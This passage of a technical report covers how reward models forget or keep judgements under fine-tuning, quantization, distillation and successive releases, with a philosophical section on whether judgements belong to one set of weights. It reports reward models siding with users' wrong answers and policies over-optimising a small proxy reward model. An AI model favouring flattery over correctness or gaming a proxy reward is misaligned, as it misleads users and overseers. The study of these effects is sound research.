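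These scores come from a policy trained with DPO, not from a reward model with a scoring layer. The same kinds of data might affect a separate reward model differently.

### When a small update ruins a reward model

A robot's reward model can lose most of what it learned after a few hundred new preferences. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) took reward models that had learned basic tasks, such as closing a drawer, and fine-tuned them on 20 to 400 preferences about style. In one case, 200 preferences favoured closing the drawer from the right. The fine-tuned reward model then gave high scores only in situations close to those in the new pairs. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but might push the table instead of the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

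They trained new policies on the updated reward models and scored their behaviour with the original task's reward. The table gives averages over five random seeds. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task and number of new preferences | Plain fine-tuning | Old preferences mixed in | Low-rank update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button, 200 | 210 | 1,035 | 1,044 |
| Walk, 50 | 328 | 561 | 482 |
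| Close a drawer, 200 | 2,971 | 2,432 | 3,576 |
| Close a drawer, 400 | 3,412 | 3,663 | 4,622 |

A real four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It succeeded in 10% of 20 trials with the fine-tuned reward model, compared with 65% with the low-rank method described below. Forgetting the task often hurt the new style as well, because a robot that no longer reaches a button can't press it in the preferred way. Plain fine-tuning scored worse on style than the low-rank update in 8 of 12 simulated comparisons.

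These reward models are small networks with three hidden layers of 256 units. The collapse may be less likely in a language reward model, because it starts with far more general knowledge and teams often have thousands of new pairs to train it on. The risk is still greatest when the new data cover a narrow range of answers and training continues until the model fits them closely.

### Replaying old preferences

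The simplest remedy is to mix old pairs into the new training data. In the two-feature example, suppose the mixture includes old pairs like a and b, with annotators choosing a 73% of the time. Fitting the length pairs requires a length weight of 3, and fitting the old pairs requires a correctness weight 1 higher than the length weight. The best fit is then a correctness weight of 4 and a length weight of 3, which keeps the old verdict and reflects the new preference.

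Replay worked well in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), which studied an agent that learned several tasks in sequence. The study measured how much higher the agent's reward predictor scored moments of success than moments with no reward. For the task the agent's policy always forgot, the final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the original in three runs with replay. Without replay, later training completely overwrote the agent's internal representations.

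Marta and colleagues' results are more mixed. Adding the old preferences beat plain fine-tuning on the original task in 11 of 12 comparisons, but not on the drawer task with 200 new preferences. The updated reward functions on that task were also almost equally far from the original, with EPIC distances of 0.311 with old data and 0.327 without. (EPIC, described earlier, is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposites.)

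Replay also requires a team to keep its old data and spend compute training on it again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, examined these demands in a system that trains a new reward model every round. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion weights labelled them in place of people. They then trained a much smaller reward model and a new policy. The small reward model started from the same base model each time, so earlier rounds could influence it only through the data.

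Training on all rounds together gave the best policies, as scored by the large reward model, and training on only the latest round was clearly worse. But drawing 1,000 pairs from all the rounds was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so most of the advantage seems to come from having more data, not from including earlier rounds. Training on all rounds also takes more compute each time. By the fourth round, the team has trained on ten batches in total, compared with four if it uses only the latest batch each round.

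Updating the reward model helped with every method. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended up scoring negative on the large reward model but still scored high on the small one. After four rounds, the large model's scores no longer collapsed in this way, though a gap between the two models' scores remained. Most methods gained little after the third round.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With reward models of 70 million weights, neither method did better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores did nearly as well by the fourth round as training on all the data. Averaging scores avoids retraining on old pairs, but every reward model has to score every answer.

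### Low-rank updates

Another approach limits how much an update can change. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

updated weights = W + BA.

If W is 256 by 256, it has 65,536 weights. With a rank of 16, B is 256 by 16 and A is 16 by 256, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. B starts at zero, so the updated model initially gives exactly the same scores as the original.

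Marta and colleagues' method, FLoRA, applies this to reward models. It needed no old data and beat plain fine-tuning on the original task in all 12 simulated comparisons. On the drawer task, its EPIC distance from the original reward function was 0.216, the smallest of any method tested, but a small distance can also mean that the model learned little. With 200 preferences on that task, FLoRA scored −94 on style, compared with −18 for plain fine-tuning. With 400, FLoRA scored higher than plain fine-tuning on style too.

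A low-rank update doesn't guarantee that a reward model keeps its old preferences. Bhandari and colleagues used LoRA throughout, training only about 1% as many parameters as the model has weights, and accuracy on helpfulness still fell by 10.7 points in one sequence. They continued training the same adapter in the second stage, whereas FLoRA starts a new one on top of a frozen reward model. This difference may affect how much the model forgets, but neither study tests it.

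Removing a fresh adapter restores the original reward model exactly, so a team can keep both versions with little extra storage and compare their judgements at any time. Marta and colleagues caution that low-rank updates may not be enough when the model has to change a lot, and that the best rank may depend on the task.

### Gradient projection

Training adjusts weights along a gradient, which gives the direction that changes the loss fastest. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for generated images while removing the part of each step that would raise the loss on old data. At every step it computes one gradient from new pairs, g_new, and another from old pairs, g_ref. If their dot product is positive, the new step also helps with the old pairs, and training uses g_new unchanged. Otherwise it uses

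g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

In the two-feature example, the new pairs push the weights for correctness and length in the direction (0, 1). Old pairs like a and b push in the direction (1, −1). The dot product is −1, so the two conflict. The squared length of (1, −1) is 2, and the formula gives

(0, 1) + ½ × (1, −1) = (½, ½).

Both weights now rise together, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3. At those values the model has learned the stronger length preference, and *a* still beats *b* by 1.

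*HPSv3++* trained on 191,466 new pairs of images from a recent generator and used 285,000 old pairs for the projection. The table shows its accuracy on the old test set and on two new ones.

| Version | Old test set | Visual quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After a further training stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

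Accuracy on old pairs fell by only 1.1 points while the reward model learned a good deal about the new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data might have lost little more, but the ablation didn't test it, so we can't tell how much of the old accuracy the projection preserved.

The share of old verdicts that changed may also be much larger than the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, but up to 45.9% of verdicts could have changed. The later stage, which used a different method, raised accuracy on the old test set by 10.2 points, so at least 10.2% of verdicts there changed.

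The update also changed the scale of the scores unevenly. The typical spread of scores among images for the same prompt doubled for the recent generator, from 2.79 to 5.63, but barely changed for an older one (3.53 to 3.65). Stretching the scores on some prompts and not others can change which policy has the higher average, even if no verdict changes.

Like replay, projection needs the old data, and it also needs an extra pass through the model on every old batch. *HPSv3++* calls this overhead negligible. The old and new batches were the same size, so the extra pass could nearly double the computation if it is run for every new batch, although the whole stage took only about two hours on eight GPUs.

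Gradient projection can protect old verdicts only where old and new gradients conflict. Bhandari and colleagues found that the angle between them was close to 90 degrees in every case, including those with the most forgetting, so projection would have removed less than 1% of the new gradient. This suggests that much forgetting accumulates over many steps that each look harmless. It doesn't prove that projection would fail, because the measurements covered only a few steps and noise in small batches can make conflicting gradients look unrelated. Even a perfect projection would protect only the average loss on a batch of old pairs, so individual verdicts could still flip.

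Generative judges may forget less if they learn from their own written verdicts through reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) didn't test judges, but it found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than when they imitate supplied texts, mainly because reinforcement learning trains them on text they have just written. The method has no direct equivalent for reward models that return only a score, because they write no text.

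### Successive releases of a judge

Teams that use a hosted judge have to decide whether to switch to each new release, but they don't choose the training data or the remedy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases from the AI company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. On three sets of answer pairs, each release's accuracy was within 2.2 percentage points of the one before it. None of the nine paired tests found a significant difference.

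Those were McNemar tests, which detect only an imbalance between changes for the worse and changes for the better. The largest set had 1,997 pairs. If a new release had changed 200 verdicts there, 113 for the worse and 87 for the better, accuracy would have fallen by 1.3 points, but the drop would not have been statistically significant. M2.7 was right on 85.7% of another set, so it could disagree with its predecessor on as many as 31% of those pairs.

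Any count of verdicts that flip between releases would also need a baseline for how many flip when the same release is run twice. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same MiniMax release, the errors correlated at about 0.7. For a judge that is right 85% of the time, this implies that two samples disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.7), or about 8% of pairs. They sampled at a fairly high temperature, and a lower one should give fewer disagreements. M2.7 also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so a comparison between releases has to control for answer order.

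Research on other language models gives some reason to expect flips between releases of similar accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2 and found more harmful flips when the gain in performance was smaller. It also trained small adapters to make the new model compatible with the old one, which reduced harmful flips while keeping most of the gain. This requires access to the weights, but a team that depends on a hosted judge can still use the repeated check described earlier if it runs the first round before the provider withdraws the current release.

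## Leanings from the base model that outlast preference training

Preference training can also leave old tendencies in place. A reward model may keep some of its base model's leanings, meaning average tendencies to rank one kind of answer above another. A leaning can persist while many individual verdicts change. Suppose a reward model ranks four answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?" before and after some training:

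| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | love | family |
| 2 | freedom | success |
| 3 | family | love |
| 4 | success | freedom |

Both times, the two words about relationships have an average rank of 2 and the two about individual goals have an average rank of 3. But four of the six pairwise verdicts flipped.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a way to look for leanings without choosing the answers in advance. They gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. This takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. Scoring every two-token reply would take billions.

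One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Across all ten reward models, whether two shared a base model explained 27% of the variance in how similarly they ranked tokens when it was the only predictor. In a regression that also included similarity in RewardBench rank, the coefficient for the base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank. The 27% is therefore not a clean estimate of the base model's influence. The two factors are hard to separate with ten models, because three of the four Gemma models were in the leaderboard's top five and all six Llama models were between 10th and 20th.

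### Llama's "freedom" and Gemma's "love"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the contrast more systematically on the same ten reward models. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. They took their words from a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated to measure agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

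Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did on the positive prompts. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as they should if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good.

The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed a random result from the other group about 61% of the time. The base model therefore makes some rankings more likely, but it is a poor predictor of any single ranking.

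The leaning is also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0. In an earlier paper, Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank about 7,000 people, things and concepts. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, at least three of which were built on Llama. The average Kendall's tau between two models' rankings was 0.55, which means they disagreed on the order of about 22% of pairs.

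A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on prompts for the best thing and on prompts for the worst. Those differences may reflect how plausible the words seem as answers to any such question rather than a preference for them.

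### The same contrast before reward training

If reward models inherit the leaning, the base models should already have it. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary as replies to the same prompts. The contrast appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, and it again reversed on the negative prompts.

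They also compared the two language models across every token they share. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as a score. The raw ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. For a word to which Gemma gives 1% and Llama 50%, it is only 3.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

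score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The second word now scores about 1.0 and the scrap of code almost zero.

Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a piece of text formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion weights) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap mostly grew with model size. That could mean a stronger leaning, but the score would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on a favourite word.

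### Training two reward models side by side

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained two of their own, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and one from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the Skywork set of about 77,000 preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Both runs used two passes through the data, batches of 16, the same learning rate and low-rank adapters of rank 32. The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 9,578, and ran an exhaustive token search on each.

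The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The average ranks levelled off about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

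Individual rankings kept changing after that. Between step 4,000 and the end, the rank correlation across the vocabulary was about 0.75 for the Llama model and 0.85 for the Gemma model, so about 12.5% and 7.5% of token pairs reversed order while the broad leaning barely moved. Many of those pairs probably involve code fragments or rare symbols whose order doesn't matter, but the top of the list changed too. Llama's highest-scoring token was "imagination" at step 1,000 and "groot" at the end, when "LOVE" had risen to second place. Best-of-N over the whole vocabulary would therefore have returned a different answer at the end than at step 1,000, even though the model's leaning was much the same.

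The checkpoint results come from one prompt and one training run per base model, so we can't compare the remaining gap with the ordinary disagreement between runs with different seeds. The paper lists a learning rate but doesn't specify whether it decreased during training. A decreasing rate is common and would by itself make rankings stabilize.

### How much data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues repeated the training with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The choice of collection made little difference, but the gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with more pairs. They estimate that mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The largest run also had about eight times as many training steps as the smallest, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new data from the effect of longer training.

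The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and more persistently. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. At the end of the Skywork run, the Qwen model's top answer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences. This answer is plainly outside the range the model was trained to score, where the base model's leanings may be strongest.

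The largest dataset in the comparison had about 632,000 preference pairs. The developers of the GRM family, which also appeared in the quantization tests, used it to train reward models from both Gemma and Llama, then trained them further on Skywork. A striking gap remained between the Gemma and Llama models. But GRM training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Without Gemma and Llama reward models trained in the ordinary way on the same data, this result doesn't show that 632,000 pairs are too few to remove those leanings.

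### From single words to full answers

Reward models normally score paragraphs, where a leaning measured on single words might have little effect. Christian and colleagues point out that a search in the earlier work for high-scoring longer replies found similar patterns. That search covered only one reward model, built on Gemma, so it did not test the contrast with Llama.

Results from short, artificial prompts can also depend on the format. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) scored five reward models on moral comparisons, first as replies to a fixed yes-or-no question and then with an instruction that suited the task. Accuracy was 42–59% with the first format and 69–79% with the second. In a test of stereotypes, one model's result changed sign. The 54 prompts in the agency and communion study vary in wording, but all ask for a single word.

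There is better evidence that the base model has some effect on how a reward model judges full answers. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did. Those built on Qwen and on Tulu, a descendant of Llama, likewise favoured Qwen's and Tulu's answers, and the pattern held for each set of training data. Training on Tulu's preference data also made reward models favour Tulu's answers more.

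Base models also pass on strengths and weaknesses. Malik and colleagues' best reward models from Llama 8B Instruct and Qwen 7B Instruct, trained on the same combined data, averaged 72.8% and 73.3% on RewardBench 2. But the Qwen model led by 9.9 points on mathematics and the Llama model by 9.8 on safety, so they must have chosen different answers on at least about a tenth of the prompts in each of those two categories. Some of this difference may not come from the base model, because accuracy in a single category also varies between seeds.

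Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured other tendencies in reward models trained with the same recipe on different base models. In one test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. In another, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence when the answer was correct.

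| Base model | Recipe | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Skywork | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen 8B | Skywork | 23.7% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 0.6B | Skywork | 43.1% | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 58.3% | 0.27 |

Changing the base family moved the rate of siding with the user by 7 points, compared with 19 for changing the model's size and 28 for changing the recipe. Each model faced only questions it could answer unaided, so the sets of questions differ a little. The base family affected confidence more than the recipe did. Leanings from the base model are therefore real in some cases but not always the largest influence, and none of these experiments measures agency and communion in full answers.

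### Why ordinary preference pairs may leave a leaning alone

If the chosen and rejected answers express about the same mix of agency and communion, training on them should do little to change the leaning. In the two-feature example, the weight on correctness likewise stayed the same because the answers were equally correct.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found evidence that leanings outlast preference training in language models that write answers. They asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training on example conversations set the models' stances early. Later training on two popular preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances, changed them less. However, with one method, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change still rose by 27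 percentage points.

Bhatia and colleagues then built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training one Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its probability of support on immigration by 53 points. The training used 9,453 prompts across all topics. A team that wants to remove a known leaning may therefore do better with a few thousand pairs that directly contrast answers on that leaning than with 100,000 general ones.

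These experiments updated all the weights, so stances can persist without low-rank training. Christian and colleagues used only low-rank adapters, so updating every weight of a reward model might still close more of the gap. The closest work to a replication also concerns language models. According to Christian and colleagues, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) found that differences between base models were largest at the start of training from human feedback, then narrowed but did not disappear.

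### Quantization and distillation

Christian and colleagues did not test whether the leanings survive either alteration. Under the noise model, quantization should affect a leaning much less than it affects close verdicts, because a leaning is an average. If rounding errors are independent from word to word, the error in an average over 100 words is a tenth of the error for one word. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, and 4-bit rounding did shift an average preference in the panda experiment described earlier.

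Studies of social bias in quantized language models also give mixed results. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that some answers flipped from biased to unbiased and others flipped the opposite way, in proportions that varied by social group. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), stereotyping rose when measured in generated text but fell when measured from probabilities. The paper attributes the fall to a general drop in the probabilities, not to weaker stereotypes. A comparison of "freedom" and "love" before and after quantization could mislead in the same way if it used only a language model's probabilities.

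Distillation into another model family could change a leaning more. A Gemma-based student of a Llama-based teacher starts with Gemma's leaning, and the teacher's labels can correct it only where the answers differ in agency or communion. If those labels work like ordinary preference pairs, the student will probably keep part of Gemma's leaning even when it matches most of the teacher's verdicts. A team could check this by running an exhaustive token search on the teacher, the student and a second Gemma-based model trained on the teacher's original preference data. If the student's token rankings were no closer to the teacher's than the second model's were, distillation would have transferred the teacher's verdicts but not its leaning.

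## Whether judgements belong to one set of weights

A distilled student can reproduce most of its teacher's verdicts and still keep its own base model's leaning. Whether the two then share their judgements depends on what sharing means. The simplest view is that a reward model's judgements are a fixed property of one set of weights, but this combines three claims that need separate tests:

- Determination: evaluators with the same weights give the same verdicts.
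- Uniqueness: evaluators with different weights give different verdicts.
- Persistence: an evaluator's verdicts survive when someone alters its weights.

A reward model's weights almost fully determine its judgements, but different weights can produce the same judgements. When the weights change, the judgements can survive to different degrees. If each set of weights produced unique judgements, any change to the weights would flip at least one verdict, so the judgements could never survive completely.

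### Same weights, same verdicts

Philosophers say that properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B when the B properties determine the A properties, so that two things can't differ in A without also differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours, because the colours can't differ unless the molecules do. It still sells for much less because El Greco didn't paint it, so price doesn't supervene on the molecules.

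A reward model's weights do not fully determine its verdicts. The same weights can give different verdicts on a few pairs of responses with close scores when the batch size changes.

One remedy is to count the prompt template, software, hardware, batch and any random draws among the things that determine a verdict. The verdict on a pair then can't change unless something on that list has changed. This is similar to the claim Donald Davidson made in 1970, when he brought supervenience into the philosophy of mind, that an object can't change mentally without changing physically. On this view, though, the judgements belong to a whole installation, and a team that downloads the weights gets only part of it.

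Another remedy keeps the judgements in the weights by treating them as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example of belief, where having a belief means being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Mumford doesn't discuss reward models, but the idea fits them well because a reward model can be disposed to prefer answer a to answer b even if nobody ever submits that pair.

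The simplest analysis is that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way if the right conditions arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this analysis. The comparisons with reward models are this report's own.

- Masks block a disposition without removing it. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck. A wrong prompt template can similarly hide what a reward model would prefer with the right one.
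- Finks add or remove a disposition just as the conditions for it arise. A device might make a live wire go dead whenever someone is about to touch it. A loading script that converts a 16-bit file to 4 bits has a similar effect, because anyone who uses it to check the original's verdicts gets the copy's.
- Mimics produce the response without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but striking it would still break it if someone nearby hated the sound and tore it apart. A server that stores old verdicts and returns them for repeated questions could make a new model appear to agree with its predecessor.

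David Lewis dealt with finks by requiring the object to keep the internal property behind the disposition long enough to produce the response. For a reward model, that property is the weights. The loading script changes them, so a check made through it doesn't count as a check of the original model.

Manley and Wasserman proposed a different analysis, in which an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of fully specified cases. For a reward model, each case would include the batch and the hardware. The weights would then determine the proportion of cases in which a pair gets each verdict, which is a weaker form of determination. A pair with a wide margin might get the same verdict in every case, and a near-tie might get the same verdict in 80% of them. One objection, given in the encyclopedia entry, is that a proportion of infinitely many possible cases is hard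 to define. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by sampling from the batches that the server actually runs.

### Different weights, same verdicts

Different sets of weights can produce the same judgements. For example, doubling every weight in a reward model's scoring layer doubles every score, which leaves every verdict unchanged. Rounding makes no difference, because doubling a binary floating-point number changes only its exponent. Even exact ties stay ties, unless a number grows too large for the format.

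Doubling a layer may seem too easy an example, since it only changes the unit of measurement. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, requires the physical bases of a shared mental kind to be "relevantly different", and a doubled layer hardly qualifies. A better example is to double the weights that produce some value inside the network and halve the weights that multiply it later. If nothing between those steps depends on the value's size, the scores stay exactly the same. Repeating this for thousands of values, with a different factor for each, gives a very different list of weights but the same reward model in every practical respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the philosopher Ken Aizawa uses the term "compensatory differences" for cases where one change makes up for another.

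Counting leads to the same conclusion for any benchmark. A reward model with 0.6 billion 16-bit weights has 2^9,600,000,000 possible settings, while RewardBench's 2,985 pairs allow only 2^2,985 patterns of verdicts, ignoring ties. On average, each pattern corresponds to 2^9,599,997,015 settings. Most of those settings would be useless on other texts, but they would all give the same verdicts on the benchmark.

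Hilary Putnam used multiple realizability in 1967 to argue that pain is not identical to any one kind of brain state. He reasoned that octopuses and people can both feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Similarly, if reward models with different weights can make the same judgements, those judgements can't be identical to any one set of weights.

Lewis replied to Putnam that such identities can hold within a limited domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" don't conflict if they refer to different weeks. Likewise, the same preference might be one pattern of weights in reward models built on Llama and another in those built on Gemma. Lewis's reply still lets us explain each model's judgements by its weights, but it doesn't show that those judgements can belong to only one set of weights.

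Multiple realization requires more than similar performance, however. In an experiment that Lawrence Shapiro discusses, scientists rerouted visual signals in ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ones. Shapiro concludes that this is poor evidence of the same ability in different brains, because the difference in the brains affected how well the ferrets saw. Similarly, two reward models trained with different seeds may be equally accurate, but if they disagree on many pairs, they are not an example of the same judgements in different weights.

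### The argument from drift

Flipped verdicts can seem to show that a reward model has no real judgements at all. The following version of that argument is a reconstruction, not one that any of the philosophers or researchers named here defends:

1. A test records the verdicts of one version of an evaluator.
2. Altering the evaluator can flip some of its verdicts, and its benchmark accuracy may not reveal this.
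3. So the test results don't carry over to an altered copy without checking.
4. If the evaluator had stable judgements, they would survive any alteration that left it fit for use.
5. So the evaluator has no stable judgements.

The evidence on quantization and fine-tuning supports the argument up to its conclusion about test results. Shewale and colleagues write that churn means "the deployed evaluator is not the one that was benchmarked". Even a copy whose judgements had not flipped would need checking, because nobody would know that in advance.

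The further conclusion that the evaluator has no stable judgements assumes that stable judgements would survive alteration, but dispositions in general don't have to. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass vase that is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. If a treatment changed that structure and toughened the glass, the vase would still have been fragile before the treatment. Similarly, a 16-bit reward model might prefer answer a in every rerun for years, while its 4-bit copy prefers b. The original's preference is still stable for anyone who keeps using the original.

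Most judgements survive small alterations. Even in the worst case among Shewale and colleagues' reward models, almost 88% of RewardBench verdicts survived 4-bit quantization. A sceptic who requires judgements to survive only small alterations therefore has grounds to doubt those about close pairs, but not judgements in general.

Verdicts that change while the weights stay the same are better evidence of instability. Yagubyan found that a judge's verdict sometimes depended on how its instructions were worded. On those questions, there is little reason to call the judge's judgements stable, whether or not it is quantized.

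### Whose judgements they are

Philosophers have recently asked a related question about chatbots: if they have anything like beliefs and desires, what has them? One candidate is the model, meaning an architecture with a particular set of weights. By this definition, a 4-bit copy is a different model from the original.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit any coherent description.

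These reasons have less force for a reward model, although neither work makes this comparison. A reward model scores each answer in a single pass and carries no memory to the next, so there is no continuing conversation to account for. Teams also want it to stay the same across prompts. Its scores put all the answers to a prompt in a single order, so its behaviour is coherent in at least that respect. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the judgements to the model, even if a model is not what we talk to in a conversation.

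Generative judges, like chatbots, behave differently under different instructions. The same weights can grade harshly or leniently, so it makes more sense to attribute the verdicts to the weights and instructions together than to the weights alone.

The question is harder still when a system combines evaluators, for example by sending close calls to a larger reward model. A similar problem arises when a conversation switches from one model to another partway through. Chalmers counts a single interlocutor, held together by the conversation, while Beckmann and Butlin's preferred account counts a new one after each switch. However the evaluators are counted, the user receives the combined system's choice, so a team needs to test that choice.

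In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes an AI system's character from the thing that has it. People sometimes call a text "so Claude", meaning typical of Anthropic's chatbot, without knowing what produced it. Loi suggests they may be recognising a real disposition, but says this needs controlled tests. Different models could have the same character, and a system could lose its character while remaining the same system. If judgements work the same way, we can ask whether two evaluators share the same judgements without first deciding whether the evaluators are the same model.

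### Four accounts of shared judgements

There are at least four plausible accounts of when two evaluators share their judgements: when they have identical weights, when they rank a stated range of inputs identically, when they give the same verdicts wherever the margin exceeds the noise, and when they have a common training history. The table applies these accounts to four hypothetical evaluators, using RewardBench as the stated range.

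| Compared with the original | Identical weights | Identical rankings | Agreement outside the noise | Common history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original with its scoring layer doubled | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lookup table of its RewardBench verdicts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A 4-bit copy that flips only near-ties | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy fine-tuned to reverse many clear verdicts | No | No | No | Yes |

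#### Identical weights

A team can check in seconds whether two reward models have identical weights by comparing their files, without collecting any answers. If the files match, the models' judgements will also match on texts that nobody has tested, apart from the few near-ties that depend on hardware or batching.

But on this account, the doubled reward model has different judgements from the original, although the two agree on every possible pair. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, discusses a similar view, that artefacts are identical only if they have the same physical make-up. He considers it too strict to be useful, because no artefact could then survive a physical change.

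#### Identical rankings

People use evaluators to rank answers, so comparing rankings tests the behaviour they rely on. The comparison works for any two evaluators, including a reward model and a generative judge with nothing in common internally. It also requires the team to state which answers the claim covers, such as replies to customers in English.

For each RewardBench pair, the lookup table could store a 64-bit fingerprint of the text and one bit for the verdict, about 24 kilobytes in all. Its churn on RewardBench would be zero, lower than that of any quantized reward model Shewale and colleagues tested. But if someone changed one word in an answer, the fingerprint would no longer match and the table would give no verdict.

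Loi makes a similar distinction about musical style. A shallow imitator of the guitarist David Gilmour can repeat his familiar phrases but can't sustain the style in a new piece. Similarly, a test of whether two evaluators share judgements should include pairs of answers that neither evaluator's developers have used before.

Requiring the rankings to match on every answer a policy might write would exclude the lookup table. But then no test could establish that the rankings were identical, because a sample can show only that disagreements are rare. One flip in a million pairs would also be enough to fail the requirement.

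#### Agreement outside the noise

If we require agreement only outside the noise, we allow for such flips. This also fits the evidence on reward models, where most flips fell within two noise scales of zero. If a reward model scored one answer slightly higher and its copy scored the other slightly higher, most people would hesitate to say that its judgements had changed.

The problem with this account is that the noise scale comes from comparing the copy with the original. A more damaging alteration has a larger noise scale, so more of its flips count as noise. In tests by Shewale and colleagues, the judge that changed most was the INT4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B. About 90% of its comparisons fell within two noise scales of zero, which would leave only a tenth to check for agreement. If an alteration scrambled a model completely, there might be almost no pairs left to check.

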